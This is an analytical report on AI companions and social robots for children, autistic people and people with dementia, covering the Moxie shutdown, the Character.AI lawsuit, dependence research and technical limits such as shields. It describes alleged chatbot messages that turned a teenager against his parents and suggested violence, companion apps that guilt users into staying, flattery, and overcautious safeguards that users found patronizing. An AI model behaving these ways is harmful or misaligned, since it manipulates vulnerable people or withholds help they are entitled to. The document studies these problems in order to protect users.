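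Moxie was a small blue robot with an expressive face, for children aged about six to nine. Maja Matarić, a co-author of the Kiwi study, co-founded its maker, Embodied, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* reports that the robot cost $799 and that Embodied made it with autistic children in mind.

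Moxie held conversations using a language model on remote servers, which Embodied paid for. In December 2024, the company announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through at the last minute, according to Gizmodo's *Moxie’s $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die*. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected all the robots to stop working, probably within days. Families posted videos of their goodbyes, and Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes some of them.

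The videos are evidence that some owners felt they were losing a companion. They are poor evidence of how common or lasting the grief was, because parents are more likely to film a tearful child than an indifferent one. Even without better evidence, a few days is clearly too little notice for a six-year-old. A company could set aside enough money to run the servers for several months, or build a robot that keeps some functions after they shut down. It could also give Kiwi's story a gentler ending, in which the space explorer who wants to go home gets there.

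Adaptation makes this kind of loss harder to repair. A parent can replace a lost teddy bear with an identical one, but a new robot would lack what the old one had learned about the child, such as that the child's hamster was sick.

A company can also disrupt a relationship by changing the product. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research on the companion app Replika, whose users reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly altered or ended the relationship. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, one person told an AI companion, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship." This complicates efforts to limit adaptation, because restoring an earlier version of a system can undo a harmful change but still feel to the user like losing a friend. People may need warning and a gradual transition even when the change is for their safety.

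Users of Character.AI came close to suddenly losing the platform in 2026. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October, it said it would wind down the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). In December it announced a winning bid of more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition and said the platform would continue (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale includes the AI models, so the new owner will be able to change the characters that people have become attached to.

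### The Texas lawsuit against Character.AI

In December 2024, the mother of an autistic 17-year-old in Texas sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google. She and her son are identified in court papers as A.F. and J.F. The account below comes from her complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), and her statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of A.F.* (2025). No court ruled on whether her allegations were true.

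According to the complaint, J.F. downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 15. His parents did not allow social media and had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but Character.AI was rated 12+. Over the next few months he almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He hurt himself, and he attacked his mother when she took his phone. She found his conversations on the app that November.

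Some of the alleged messages were affectionate. One character said it could never express how much it adored him, and others called him sweet and charming. Other messages portrayed his parents more harshly than he did. When he said they were somewhat overprotective, a character replied that they were "way too protective" and would not let him grow up. When he planned to show them his injuries to get their help, a character said they did not sound like people who would care. The complaint also says that a chatbot suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time. In one conversation, however, a character made him promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline.

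A.F. testified in September 2025 that her son was living in a residential treatment center and needed constant monitoring. If the messages are genuine, they were unacceptable whether or not they caused his illness. It is harder to establish that they did cause it. The timing fits the family's account, but a teenager who is becoming ill for another reason may also withdraw from his family and spend more time on his phone. The family also had only some of the conversations, and the company held the rest.

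The role of adaptation is also unclear. Several characters allegedly criticized his parents in similar terms. A system that had slowly learned about J.F. might do this, but so might chatbots that agree with any angry teenager from the first day. In the second case, limiting how far the system could change would have done little to protect him. The message about killing his parents called for an output limit, which would have blocked it regardless of how the system came to produce it.

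The case never reached trial. Character.AI argued that J.F. had agreed to arbitration. A.F. said the contract limited the company's liability to $100. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google said it was separate from Character.AI and took a cautious approach to AI. *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that in October 2025 a judge let one of the suit's two children proceed in court, after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover the claims. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026.

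Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reports that the court dismissed the case on October 21, 2026, at the request of both sides and without ruling on the merits. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the family cannot bring the same claims again. By then, Moen found, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The closest was a 2025 Florida ruling that let most of another family's claims against Character.AI go forward, but that case settled too. Without a trial, the public may never learn what the company's records show about how its characters responded to J.F.

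### The evidence for five suspected causes

Researchers and families blame several features of chatbots and robots for unhealthy bonds. In the table, "moderate" means at least one experiment with people supports the claim, and "weak" means the support comes from correlations, theory or individual accounts.

| Feature | Evidence that it strengthens attachment | Evidence that it causes dependence |
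|---|---|---|
| Memory | Mixed | Weak |
| Simulated feeling | Moderate | Weak and conflicting |
| Constant availability | Weak | Weak |
| Agreement | Moderate for wanting to return | Weak |
| Appeals not to leave | Unclear | Moderate for staying longer, weak for lasting dependence |

Experiments on memory have produced conflicting results. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, daily conversation mattered more than memory, whereas children grew closer to a robot that remembered them. Children may care more about being remembered, or five days may be too short for a chatbot to learn much worth remembering. The teenagers' Reddit posts also link memory with attachment, but we cannot separate its effect from that of hundreds of hours of conversation.

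**Simulated feeling.** *I am here for you* cites an experiment in which people felt a stronger bond after a week with a relational chatbot than with one that had a less personal style. Expressing warmth therefore seems to strengthen attachment, at least for a while, but it is less consistently linked to dependence. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who believed that the chatbot shared their emotions were more emotionally dependent, yet the engaging voice produced lower dependence scores than text. A cold manner is not a safe default either, because heavy users of the neutral voice fared badly.

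**Constant availability.** *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) draws on attachment theory, which holds that people become attached to partners they perceive as safe and reliable. A chatbot answers at any hour, costs little and doesn't get annoyed by repeated messages, which few friends can match. Availability is therefore a plausible cause of attachment, but word games are always available too, so it may not be enough on its own. The main evidence is the link between time spent and worse outcomes, but people who are already lonely may spend more time with chatbots. Researchers could test availability directly by switching a chatbot off overnight for a random half of its users.

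**Agreement.** The flattering chatbot in the Stanford study made people keener to use it again and less willing to make up after a quarrel. A teenager who does not make up with her friend has one fewer person to talk to the next time she is upset, and may turn to the chatbot instead. Agreement could plausibly lead to dependence in this way, but the experiment did not follow people for long enough to see whether it did. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it, but the trust could be a cause or a result of the dependence.

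*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when people said goodbye. Some characters made users feel guilty or warned them they would miss something, and some role-played physically holding them back. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. There is much less evidence that they cause lasting dependence or work on children, although a small child may find it especially hard to leave a toy that seems sad.

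The strength of evidence needed for a limit also depends on how much users would lose from it. They would lose almost nothing from a ban on guilt-inducing farewells, since a robot can still say goodbye, so the existing evidence is enough. A ban on memory would prevent reminiscence therapy and make tutors less helpful, and the evidence for that ban is weaker.

All five features can exist in a system that never adapts. A fixed chatbot can agree with everyone and beg every user to stay. Adaptation lets a system choose which features to use with each user. If the system is rewarded for minutes of use, it may learn that one boy stays when it sounds hurt and that another stays when it praises him. It could also learn to stop begging a girl who finds it annoying, and so drop a behavior that might have driven her away. The experiments with simulated users showed that training can produce this kind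 of targeting for harmful advice. It would be reasonable to expect the same for attachment, but the trials with real people have tested only separate parts of that prediction.

### What a bond can do for someone

Attachment can also be useful. People work harder with a teacher they like, and a patient's relationship with a therapist is an ordinary part of treatment. An autistic teenager who finds conversation exhausting might rehearse a difficult phone call ten times with a chatbot, when a family member might lose patience. The teenager would be less likely to do some of that practice if they felt nothing for the chatbot.

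Companions can also comfort people. *Irresponsible Counselors* reviews research on Replika in which many users described friendship and emotional support, though some of the studies also found strong dependence. One study described a group of "satisfied dependents," who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. A regulator who looked at only one of these measures would either count these users as a success or want to protect them, depending on the measure.

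Critics of strict limits can also argue that the word "dependence" makes reliance sound harmful when it may not be. Many people rely on a hearing aid or a guide dog and would be distressed to lose it, and nobody thinks they should need it less. This is a good reason not to treat distress at separation as a disorder. It is less convincing when someone is losing sleep or friends because of their AI use, since a hearing aid doesn't have those effects.

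It also matters what the person would have without the AI. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. Taking the AI away would not have given that person anyone to talk to. For a widower with dementia whose children live abroad, a conversation with a robot may replace an evening of silence, and a limit meant to protect his friendships would not help him if he has none.

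### Telling a helpful bond from a harmful one

The most useful sign of whether a bond with a robot is helping a person is how their contact with other people changes. If a boy uses his robot to practice asking to join a game, and then asks two classmates at recess, the bond is helping him. It isn't helping if he stops going outside at recess because the robot is easier to play with. A teacher or nurse can also count these contacts, even if the person cannot fill in a questionnaire.

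Counts of human contact should be compared with those for similar people who don't have the AI, because contact can change for many reasons. Suppose a woman with dementia has five visits a month before she gets a robot and three a month a year later. If visits to similar residents without robots also fell from five to three, the robot is probably not the cause. If those residents' visits fell only to four, the robot might be the cause, and someone should ask her family whether they visit less because it keeps her company.

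More contact is also not always better. An autistic man who stops going to a weekly party he never enjoyed and spends the time talking to one close friend has less contact but may be happier. Whether he thinks he sees enough of people he likes is a better measure than how many conversations he has.

Other signs concern what the person does when in trouble. A girl who tells her robot that she is being bullied and then tells her mother has used the robot to practice saying it. If she tells only the robot, the adults who could stop the bullying will not know about it. The alleged message telling J.F. that his parents would not care about his injuries risked keeping him from telling them. This risk exists even if a child uses a chatbot for only five minutes a day.

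A short break can help distinguish attachment from dependence. Someone who is attached may miss a system for a few days but will still eat, sleep and see friends, while someone who is dependent may be unable to manage without it. The break should be planned, because taking a companion away can itself cause distress, as it did for a few people in the PARO trial. A child can have the robot's return date marked on a calendar, and a person with dementia will probably need a caregiver nearby who can explain, repeatedly if necessary, where it has gone.

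## Deciding who gets limits and who may change them

A company has to decide which users are vulnerable before it can limit how its system adapts to them. It can ask for proof of age, rely on what people say about themselves, infer vulnerability from their behavior, or give everyone strict settings that they can later loosen.

| Method | Vulnerable people it misses | People it restricts needlessly | Privacy cost |
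|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of age | Children who get around the check, and all vulnerable adults | Mature teenagers, and adults who will not prove their age | High, because everyone has to give proof |
| Self-disclosure | Anyone who does not know, or does not say | People who disclose a condition but need no limit | Moderate, because users choose what to reveal |
| Inference from behavior | Anyone whose behavior looks ordinary | Anyone who resembles a vulnerable user | High, because the system has to analyze everyone |
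| Strict settings until changed | Anyone who loosens them too readily | Everyone who would be fine without them | Low |

Requiring users to prove their age means collecting data about every adult to find the children. Ambrose, who works at a US think tank, opposes it for this reason in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose would instead let parents mark a phone or tablet as a child's when they set it up. The device would then signal to apps and websites that its user is underage, and they would block age-restricted content. The chatbot company would not have to collect any more data.

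Parents would have to turn this signal on, though, and it wouldn't protect a girl who borrows her older brother's phone. It also treats a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old alike, and it depends on apps having the right age rating. The age block on J.F.'s phone, for instance, let Character.AI through. Age checks would also miss adults who may need limits, such as an 80-year-old with dementia.

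Self-disclosure gives people more control, but some people with dementia do not recognize that they have the condition. Other people may withhold a diagnosis on purpose. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Situating Vulnerability* that users learn which disclosures lead to restrictions. People will stop mentioning a diagnosis if doing so makes a chatbot less useful.

If strict settings apply to everyone, the system doesn't need to know anyone's age or health. Xu and colleagues object to this, partly because some people benefit from a warm chatbot. They cite research in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among students, and they expect people who lose such conversations on one platform to look for them on another with fewer safeguards. Letting people change the settings reduces these problems. But someone who agrees to whatever a friendly chatbot suggests will also agree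 to turn off their own protection, so the system should never suggest it.

A company can apply some limits to every user without identifying who is vulnerable, such as a permanent ban on messages that make users feel guilty for leaving. It needs to identify vulnerable users only for limits that would take away something other users value, such as restrictions on memory.

### Why most of the people a detector flags may not be vulnerable

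Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and a program tries to detect them from their conversations. Its sensitivity is 90 percent, which means it flags 90 percent of the vulnerable users. Its specificity is 95 percent, which means it correctly leaves 95 percent of the others alone. With 10,000 users, the results are:

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
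| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 people the program flags are vulnerable, or about 27 percent, because users who are not vulnerable far outnumber those who are. The program still classifies almost 95 percent of all users correctly. In a memory clinic where 60 percent of users are vulnerable, the same program would be right about 96 percent of the people it flagged.

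A second check can reduce the false alarms. If the system flags only people whom two independent checks both flag, and each check is as accurate as the first, about 87 percent of the people flagged will be vulnerable. But the system will miss 38 of the 200 vulnerable users instead of 20. Two checks of the same conversations are also unlikely to be independent. Both might well wrongly flag a novelist who uses a chatbot to draft the diary of a lonely twelve-year-old.

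The harm from false alarms depends on what the chatbot does after flagging someone. The 490 people wrongly flagged lose little if it only becomes more careful about flattery, but if it messages their families, they may have to convince their relatives that nothing is wrong.

A company could also use the detector to exploit the people it finds. In the earlier worked example, manipulating someone raised the chatbot's expected rating only if the chance that the person was susceptible was above two-thirds. Manipulation would therefore raise the expected rating at 87 percent but not at 27 percent. Better detection helps a company protect people more precisely, but it also increases the ratings the chatbot can gain by exploiting them.

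One precaution is to let a flag change a user's limits but keep the flag out of the data the system learns from. Xu and colleagues also want systems to infer only what they need for a response, and to let each assessment expire. If a woman says her neighbors are plotting against her, a chatbot can avoid confirming it without deciding whether she has psychosis or storing a guess about her diagnosis.

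### Fixed categories, layers and vulnerability that begins during use

Lists of vulnerable groups are hard to apply because one person can belong to several groups. Xu and colleagues give the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for older, ill and isolated people conflict, a system may apply the strictest, which would leave people with the most problems facing the most restrictions.

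The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers instead of labels. She was writing about research ethics, where committees often give extra protection to listed groups. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* explains that layers can overlap and that a person can acquire or shed them one at a time. Each layer is a disposition, so it may do no harm until something triggers it. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* adds that some layers have cascading effects.

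Suppose a widow has mild memory loss, lives alone and manages her savings online. She may be fine until her daughter moves abroad and she starts asking a chatbot what to do with the money. Her memory will not improve, but her nephew could visit every week, or her bank could delay large transfers. Either would reduce the danger without changing the chatbot. Someone who only labeled her a dementia patient might overlook both options.

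Labels can also do harm. *Shared decision making in mental health* argues that calling people with mental illness vulnerable can stigmatize them and lead researchers to exclude them from studies, which means less is known about how to help them. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* warns against using statistics about older people to infer that a particular older person is vulnerable.

Research on actual chatbot use supports looking beyond age and diagnosis. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined chatbot conversations and found that the most common sources of vulnerability were social, such as isolation, a relationship crisis or a quarrel. Mental health problems were also very common. Some people turned to AI in a crisis even though they had strong support from others. Most of these troubles can happen to anyone, and many are temporary.

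There are still real differences between groups. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that psychologically vulnerable users had lower and more volatile moods than healthy users while using the companions, and that differences persisted afterward. People who were already struggling would probably have had lower moods anyway, so the finding does not show that the companions affected them more.

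The system itself can also make a person vulnerable, which Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) call emergent vulnerability in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*. Someone with no obvious risk factors may come to feel responsible for a chatbot's welfare, or keep paying for a subscription to avoid losing a relationship. Teo and colleagues cite a study in which people mostly grew attached to chatbots over time rather than setting out to find a companion. A questionnaire at sign-up cannot detect this vulnerability because it does not exist yet. Laws have a similar limitation because they usually protect people whose vulnerabilities are known in advance.

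One great advantage of categories is that an outsider can check them. A parent or inspector can confirm that a user is nine, but finding out whether a user is becoming isolated requires analyzing private conversations, which is as prone to error as any other detection method. Xu and colleagues also accept that conversations may never reveal the most important risk to children, which is that thousands of ordinary exchanges with a chatbot teach them what to expect from a relationship.

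They would therefore let group membership raise the starting level of protection, then base later decisions on the person's situation. This seems sensible for children, who would start with stricter settings because of their age. It gives much less reason to restrict autistic adults, since the evidence does not show that they generally have poorer judgment.

### How chatbots change their advice when a user discloses autism

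A label can change a chatbot's advice even if nobody meant it to trigger a limit. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, using 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, such as that they are introverted or uninterested in romance. For each, they wrote a dilemma with two options, such as a tired office worker asking whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest.

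Six language models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, and then all six answered them with and without a statement that the user was autistic. The models also answered after the user claimed to have the stereotypical trait or its opposite, such as poor or good social skills, so the researchers could check whether disclosing autism changed the advice in the same way as claiming the stereotypical trait. The researchers collected 345,000 responses in all.

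Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in half of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Advice about social invitations changed the most. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining them 15.5 percent of the time when the user did not mention autism and 74.4 percent of the time when the user did. Across the six models, disclosure made a recommendation to decline about 2.4 times as likely.

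Most of the models also became more likely to recommend a familiar film rather than a new one, staying home rather than going on a date, and letting a stranger's rudeness pass rather than confronting him. Disclosure made little difference to advice about whether to be honest.

Stereotypes explain only part of this. The correlation between the effect of disclosing autism and the effect of claiming a stereotypical trait averaged between 0.01 and 0.33, depending on the model. The test also allowed only two answers, which ruled out some of the best advice, such as going for one drink and leaving early. All six models are now well behind the leading ones, and newer models may behave differently.

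Wohn and colleagues then showed examples to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice supportive, and one said they would rather not be pushed into something that led to burnout. Another said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." One participant was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the advice made sense. Sometimes the same person found the changes helpful in one situation and patronizing in another.

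Several participants liked the more specific and direct style that came with disclosing autism, and most said they would tell a chatbot they were autistic if they wanted advice about other people. But they wanted control over how it used the information. They suggested describing traits instead of giving a diagnosis, choosing between modes, or disclosing autism only in a temporary chat that would not affect later ones. These options would let an autistic man ask for literal, concrete answers without also getting more advice to stay home.

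This is especially important for a system that adapts. If it stores that a user is autistic, it may recommend staying home every time he asks. If he follows the advice, the system may record that he prefers staying home and recommend it more strongly. He could notice this by asking the same question with and without the disclosure, as one participant suggested.

An explanation may be a weaker check, because participants often judged the advice less harshly after reading the model's reasons. One had assumed that a model was being condescending, but then read that the advice took the user's comfort into account. The reasons may have been good, but a plausible reason can also make stereotyped advice seem considerate.

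### Safeguards that people with cognitive impairment objected to

Systems made for people with cognitive impairment already limit what their users can do. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used generative AI for company, medical questions, memory training or managing their health. The researchers interviewed 31 of them, 22 with mild impairment and nine with moderate impairment. For the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment, they interviewed a doctor or relative.

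The researchers found five kinds of limit. The examples and objections in the table often come from different people.

| Limit | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious answers | An app would not say whether a man's dizziness was serious | It always said to ask a doctor, even when a general idea was enough |
| Another person's approval | A man needed a second person's face scan to change a reminder time | People needed permission for things they could decide themselves |
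| Prompts to think first | An app asked a man to recall whether he had opened a certain drawer when he lost his medicine | The questions were exhausting when someone was tired |
| Limits on companionship | A chatbot stopped talking and told a man to do something else | Talking to AI was more convenient than talking to people |
| Warnings and controls | An app announced that it was recording | The user did not understand what that meant and felt uneasy |

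Almost everyone with mild impairment had trouble with some of these limits, and so did many people with moderate impairment. The man with dizziness trusted the app more because it had not given him a definite answer. But he resented being told to consult his family about things he could decide himself, and said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Whether someone objects therefore depends on the decision as well as the person. Requiring approval to change an insulin dose is much easier to justify than requiring it to move a reminder from eight o'clock to nine.

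Limits that are each reasonable can also become a burden together. One woman said that tasks she could once do herself now took many steps and involved other people. Her time for chatting and range of information were both restricted, and keeping track of it all was hard work.

People with severe impairment seemed to object much less. One caregiver said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues warn against treating this as acceptance. These users spent less time with AI and expected less from it, and caregivers often handled the difficult steps for them. Some may also have been unable to recognize or express a problem. But some acceptance is probably real. One man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry, but was now "just right for me."

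Reducing risk and being able to oversee the system mattered more to caregivers than to users. If a company tests a product on people with severe impairment but asks only their caregivers about it, the strictest version may get the best reviews. People with mild impairment can still describe what living under these limits is like, so their objections are valuable evidence of what others may no longer be able to say.

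### Consent as abilities change

Kubota and colleagues describe three kinds of consent for people with dementia. In direct consent, a person who understands the decision makes it. In advance consent, she records her wishes while she can still decide, for use when she no longer can. In proxy consent, someone else decides for her. They cite a recommendation to combine all three, but there is no standard procedure, and people disagree even about who should be responsible for consenting.

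Consent also has to be repeated, because a person with dementia may no longer understand a question they understood six months earlier. Researchers call this ongoing consent. A robot or caregiver asks again at intervals and explains the choice in a way that suits the person's stage of dementia, with pictures if they help. The person can withdraw at any time, in words or by showing distress.

A robot's ability to adapt is another reason to ask for consent more than once. A woman who agrees to a robot in January cannot know how it will behave in June, after it has learned her habits, so someone should ask her again whenever its behavior has changed substantially. If she becomes confused in the evenings, they can ask her in the morning.

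The case of the woman with dementia and diabetes who wanted more than ten popsicles a day shows that decisions about limits depend heavily on who is asked and when.

**Direct consent.** If someone asks her now, she will choose the popsicles. She may understand that they upset her stomach but not what they do to her blood sugar. If she understands both and still wants them, overruling her is hard to justify, since other adults with diabetes are allowed to eat what they like.

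**Advance consent.** Years earlier, she might have written that she wanted her diabetes kept under control. But she might not have known that she would also have cancer, or that popsicles would be one of her few pleasures. She could hardly have anticipated a robot that could distract her from them. Someone else would have to interpret her instructions, and might do so according to their own wishes.

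**Proxy consent.** A caregiver may know a woman with cognitive impairment well enough to guess what she would have wanted. Letting a robot refuse her would also spare the caregiver an argument ten times a day. That is an understandable motive, but it doesn't show that she would agree.

A robot's user could withdraw her consent by becoming upset, but the better the robot is at distracting her, the less chance she has to object.

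No single kind of consent settles the matter, but together they suggest a compromise. Kubota and colleagues point out that people who can no longer carry out their decisions can often still say what they want. Her doctor and family could agree on a daily number of popsicles, and perhaps find a sugar-free kind. The robot could offer her those, tell her truthfully why she can't have more, and tell a caregiver if she is upset. It should not learn by trial and error which distraction works best. If she has only a few months to live, the doctor and family might decide that her pleasure matters more than her blood sugar.

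A similar arrangement could govern other changes to a robot's limits. For example, a caregiver and a clinician could together approve a new starting point for the cap on total change, after asking the person herself. In an emergency, one caregiver should be able to tighten a limit alone, but the change should expire after a few days unless someone else agrees to it. A change that saves the caregiver work deserves a second opinion, because the caregiver has an interest in it. The company that sells the robot should not be able to approve looser limits on a customer's behalf.

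### Parents and teenagers

Parents' authority should shrink over time, rather than grow like caregivers', because children usually become more capable of deciding for themselves. A seven-year-old cannot judge whether her AI tutor should remember what she says about her friends, but many sixteen-year-olds can.

Ambrose favors parental controls over uniform rules because families and children differ. Parents could set time limits, privacy settings and content filters, if these controls are easy to find and understand. This works well when parents have time to use the controls and do so in the child's interest. It does little for a child whose parents never open the settings, and it could harm a boy whose violent father reads everything the boy writes.

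A mother could set limits on a chatbot, such as turning off memory or romantic role-play, without reading her daughter's conversations. Her daughter could then confide in the chatbot before she was ready to tell her mother. If she knew her mother could read every word, she might not tell either of them. But privacy can also keep parents from learning what a chatbot is telling their child. According to the complaint in the Texas lawsuit, J.F.'s mother discovered what the characters were telling him only when she found his conversations.

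As a compromise, the system could alert a parent only to signs of serious danger, or alert another trusted adult if the danger may come from the parent. Because serious danger is rare, many of these alerts would be false. A parent who receives one should treat it as a reason to ask how things are going, not as proof that something is wrong.

Teenagers should be able to tighten their own limits without a parent's permission, such as by having a chatbot delete its memory of them or shut off at ten at night. Parents could gradually hand over the power to loosen limits. For example, a thirteen-year-old might need permission to turn on memory, while a sixteen-year-old could decide about memory but still need permission to use a romantic companion chatbot.

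At eighteen, she should also be able to see and delete whatever her parents allowed the system to store about her. The same should apply to autistic teenagers. Some will want their parents to keep helping with these settings and can choose that, but an autism diagnosis is not enough reason for parents to stay in charge.

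## Writing limits that a machine can follow

Once parents, clinicians and a company agree on a limit, someone has to write it in a form that software can apply. A program cannot check an instruction like "Take it slowly and don't get clingy", even though it is a sensible thing to ask of a robot.

Suppose a seven-year-old girl reads aloud to a robot three times a week. The robot picks the stories, gives hints and praise, and learns from the results. Her parents and teacher agree on six rules. In the table, d is the level of a proposed story, p is the level at which the last session ended, and m is the number of minutes since this session began.

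| Rule | Version that software can check | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stories range from level 1 to level 5 | 1 ≤ d ≤ 5 | The level of each story |
| The level moves by at most one step per session | −1 ≤ d − p ≤ 1 | A record of the last session |
| Sessions last 15 minutes, unless she stops sooner | End when m = 15 | A clock |
| The robot never appeals to her to stay | Never use a sentence labeled "appeal" | A label on every sentence |
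| Distress never counts as engagement | If distress = 1, engagement reward = 0 | A way to detect distress |
| An adult approves any other change | Every other setting stays fixed | A record of approvals |

The range limits which levels the robot can use, and the one-step rule limits how fast it can move between them. Even with both limits, the robot can move a girl from level 4 to level 1 in three sessions. If her teacher thinks that is too far, he can narrow the range to levels 3 to 5.

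The approval rule matters most because it keeps everything else the same by default. The robot cannot start using a sadder voice or asking about her friends just because nobody thought to forbid it.

The distress rule deals with a weakness in how robots measure engagement. Stolarz and colleagues built a robot similar to this one that plays a memory game in which people repeat sequences of three, five or seven emotions. The robot chooses the length of each sequence and the kind of feedback. It learns from the player's results and from engagement, which software estimates from camera images. Such software might well rate a child as engaged when she is staring at the screen close to tears.

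The robot should also learn from sessions in which she gets upset, but it should count her distress only as a negative outcome. If it discarded those sessions, it would never find out that level 4 stories upset her.

### Putting a ceiling on harm

Within the six rules, the robot still has to decide what to do. Engineers often write its goal as a constrained objective:

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

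while keeping E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ b for each kind of cost

E stands for the expected value, or long-run average, and T is the number of sessions. In each session, r is the reward, such as the number of new words she reads correctly, and c is a cost, such as minutes of distress. The bound b is the highest cost the adults will accept. If there are several costs, such as distress and abandoned stories, each has its own bound. A bound is stricter than subtracting a penalty from the reward, because enough extra reading could outweigh the penalty.

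However, a bound on the average can still permit serious harm to one person. Suppose 100 children use the robot, and the bound is an average of one minute of distress per session. If 99 of them are upset for half a minute and one girl cries through all 15 minutes of every session, the average is still within the bound.

| Limit on distress | Result for these children | Does the robot pass? |
|---|---|---|
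| Average of at most 1 minute | 0.65 minutes | Yes |
| At most 1 percent of children above 5 minutes | 1 percent | Yes |
| Average of at most 1 minute among the worst-affected 5 percent | 3.4 minutes | No |
| At most 1 minute for every child | 15 minutes for one girl | No |

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives formulas for limiting the probability of a bad outcome and the average of the worst cases. A limit on probability would not help the girl, because she counts as one child whether she cries for six minutes or fifteen. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes comparing the whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model, so that no level of harm becomes more likely than before. For the reading robot, a natural reference would be the same robot with its learning switched off.

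The same problem occurs in training language models. Peng, Guo and colleagues call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). They score each reply for harm and treat any score above zero as unsafe. If one reply scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the model passes even though one reply is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training under that limit made it no safer, but training with a limit on every prompt reduced the number of unsafe replies.

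Their method counts every score below zero as zero. The two replies then score 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and the model fails, because a very safe reply can no longer offset an unsafe one. They tested this on two small models and used another model to score harm, so the protection is only as good as those scores.

For the reading robot, the equivalent is a separate bound for each child:

for every child u, E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T | u] ≤ b

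This would protect the girl who always cries, but it still averages over time. A child with 14 calm sessions and one in which she cries for 15 minutes also averages one minute, so the robot passes. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) closes this gap by applying the bound again at every point the process can reach. In this example, the expected crying from any point on would have to stay within the limit whatever had happened before, so the robot could not offset a terrible week with the calm month before it.

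Meeting this stricter limit well can require some memory. Suppose two girls are about to start the same hard story, and one has had such a bad morning that her limit for further distress is zero. A robot that considers only the story must withhold it from both girls, but a robot that also knows about their mornings can give it to the other girl. Gan and Mandal prove that their method can efficiently find a nearly optimal policy of this kind, and that the robot needs to store only a running target for reward and cost. Parents worried about privacy could therefore let a robot go easy on their daughter after a bad day without letting it keep a transcript.

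All these limits depend on estimates, which a robot must make from only a few sessions with each child. The autistic children who played with the robot Kiwi averaged about fourteen sessions each. A robot may have to upset a child several times before it has enough data to detect that it is breaking her limit. When adults can name a harmful action in advance, it is better to block it outright.

### A shield between the robot and the child

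A shield is a separate program that stops a learning system from taking forbidden actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two designs. The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check each action the learner chooses and replace only those that break a rule.

A shield that replaces actions could stop the reading robot from raising the difficulty too quickly. For example, the girl's last session might have ended at level 2. Today she has just read a level 3 story without a mistake, and the policy proposes level 4 because it has the highest estimated reward. The shield calculates that level 4 is two levels above where the last session ended, and substitutes another level 3 story.

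At minute 13, she puts the book down and says she is tired. The policy selects a line saying that the robot will be lonely without her, because sad farewells led to longer sessions in training with simulated children. That line is labeled "appeal," so the shield replaces it with an approved goodbye. The robot tells her that she read well and that it will see her on Thursday.

The designers also have to decide what the robot learns from a blocked proposal. They can penalize the proposal, so that the policy makes such proposals less often, or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, if she enjoys the level 3 story, the policy's estimate for level 4 goes up, although she has never read a level 4 story. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield has to stay on after training either way, because the finished policy may still propose forbidden actions. If a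 company removed the shield because the robot seemed well behaved, the sad farewells might come back.

A good shield also has to block actions that would break a limit later. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank holds 100 liters. Once its valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two liters flow in each second. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Similarly, if a story can take five minutes and the robot may not stop in the middle of one, the shield has to block any new story after minute 10.

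A shield is useful because people can check it without understanding the policy. A teacher can read a rule that forbids a two-level jump, and the rule applies the same way whether the policy is a small table or a large neural network.

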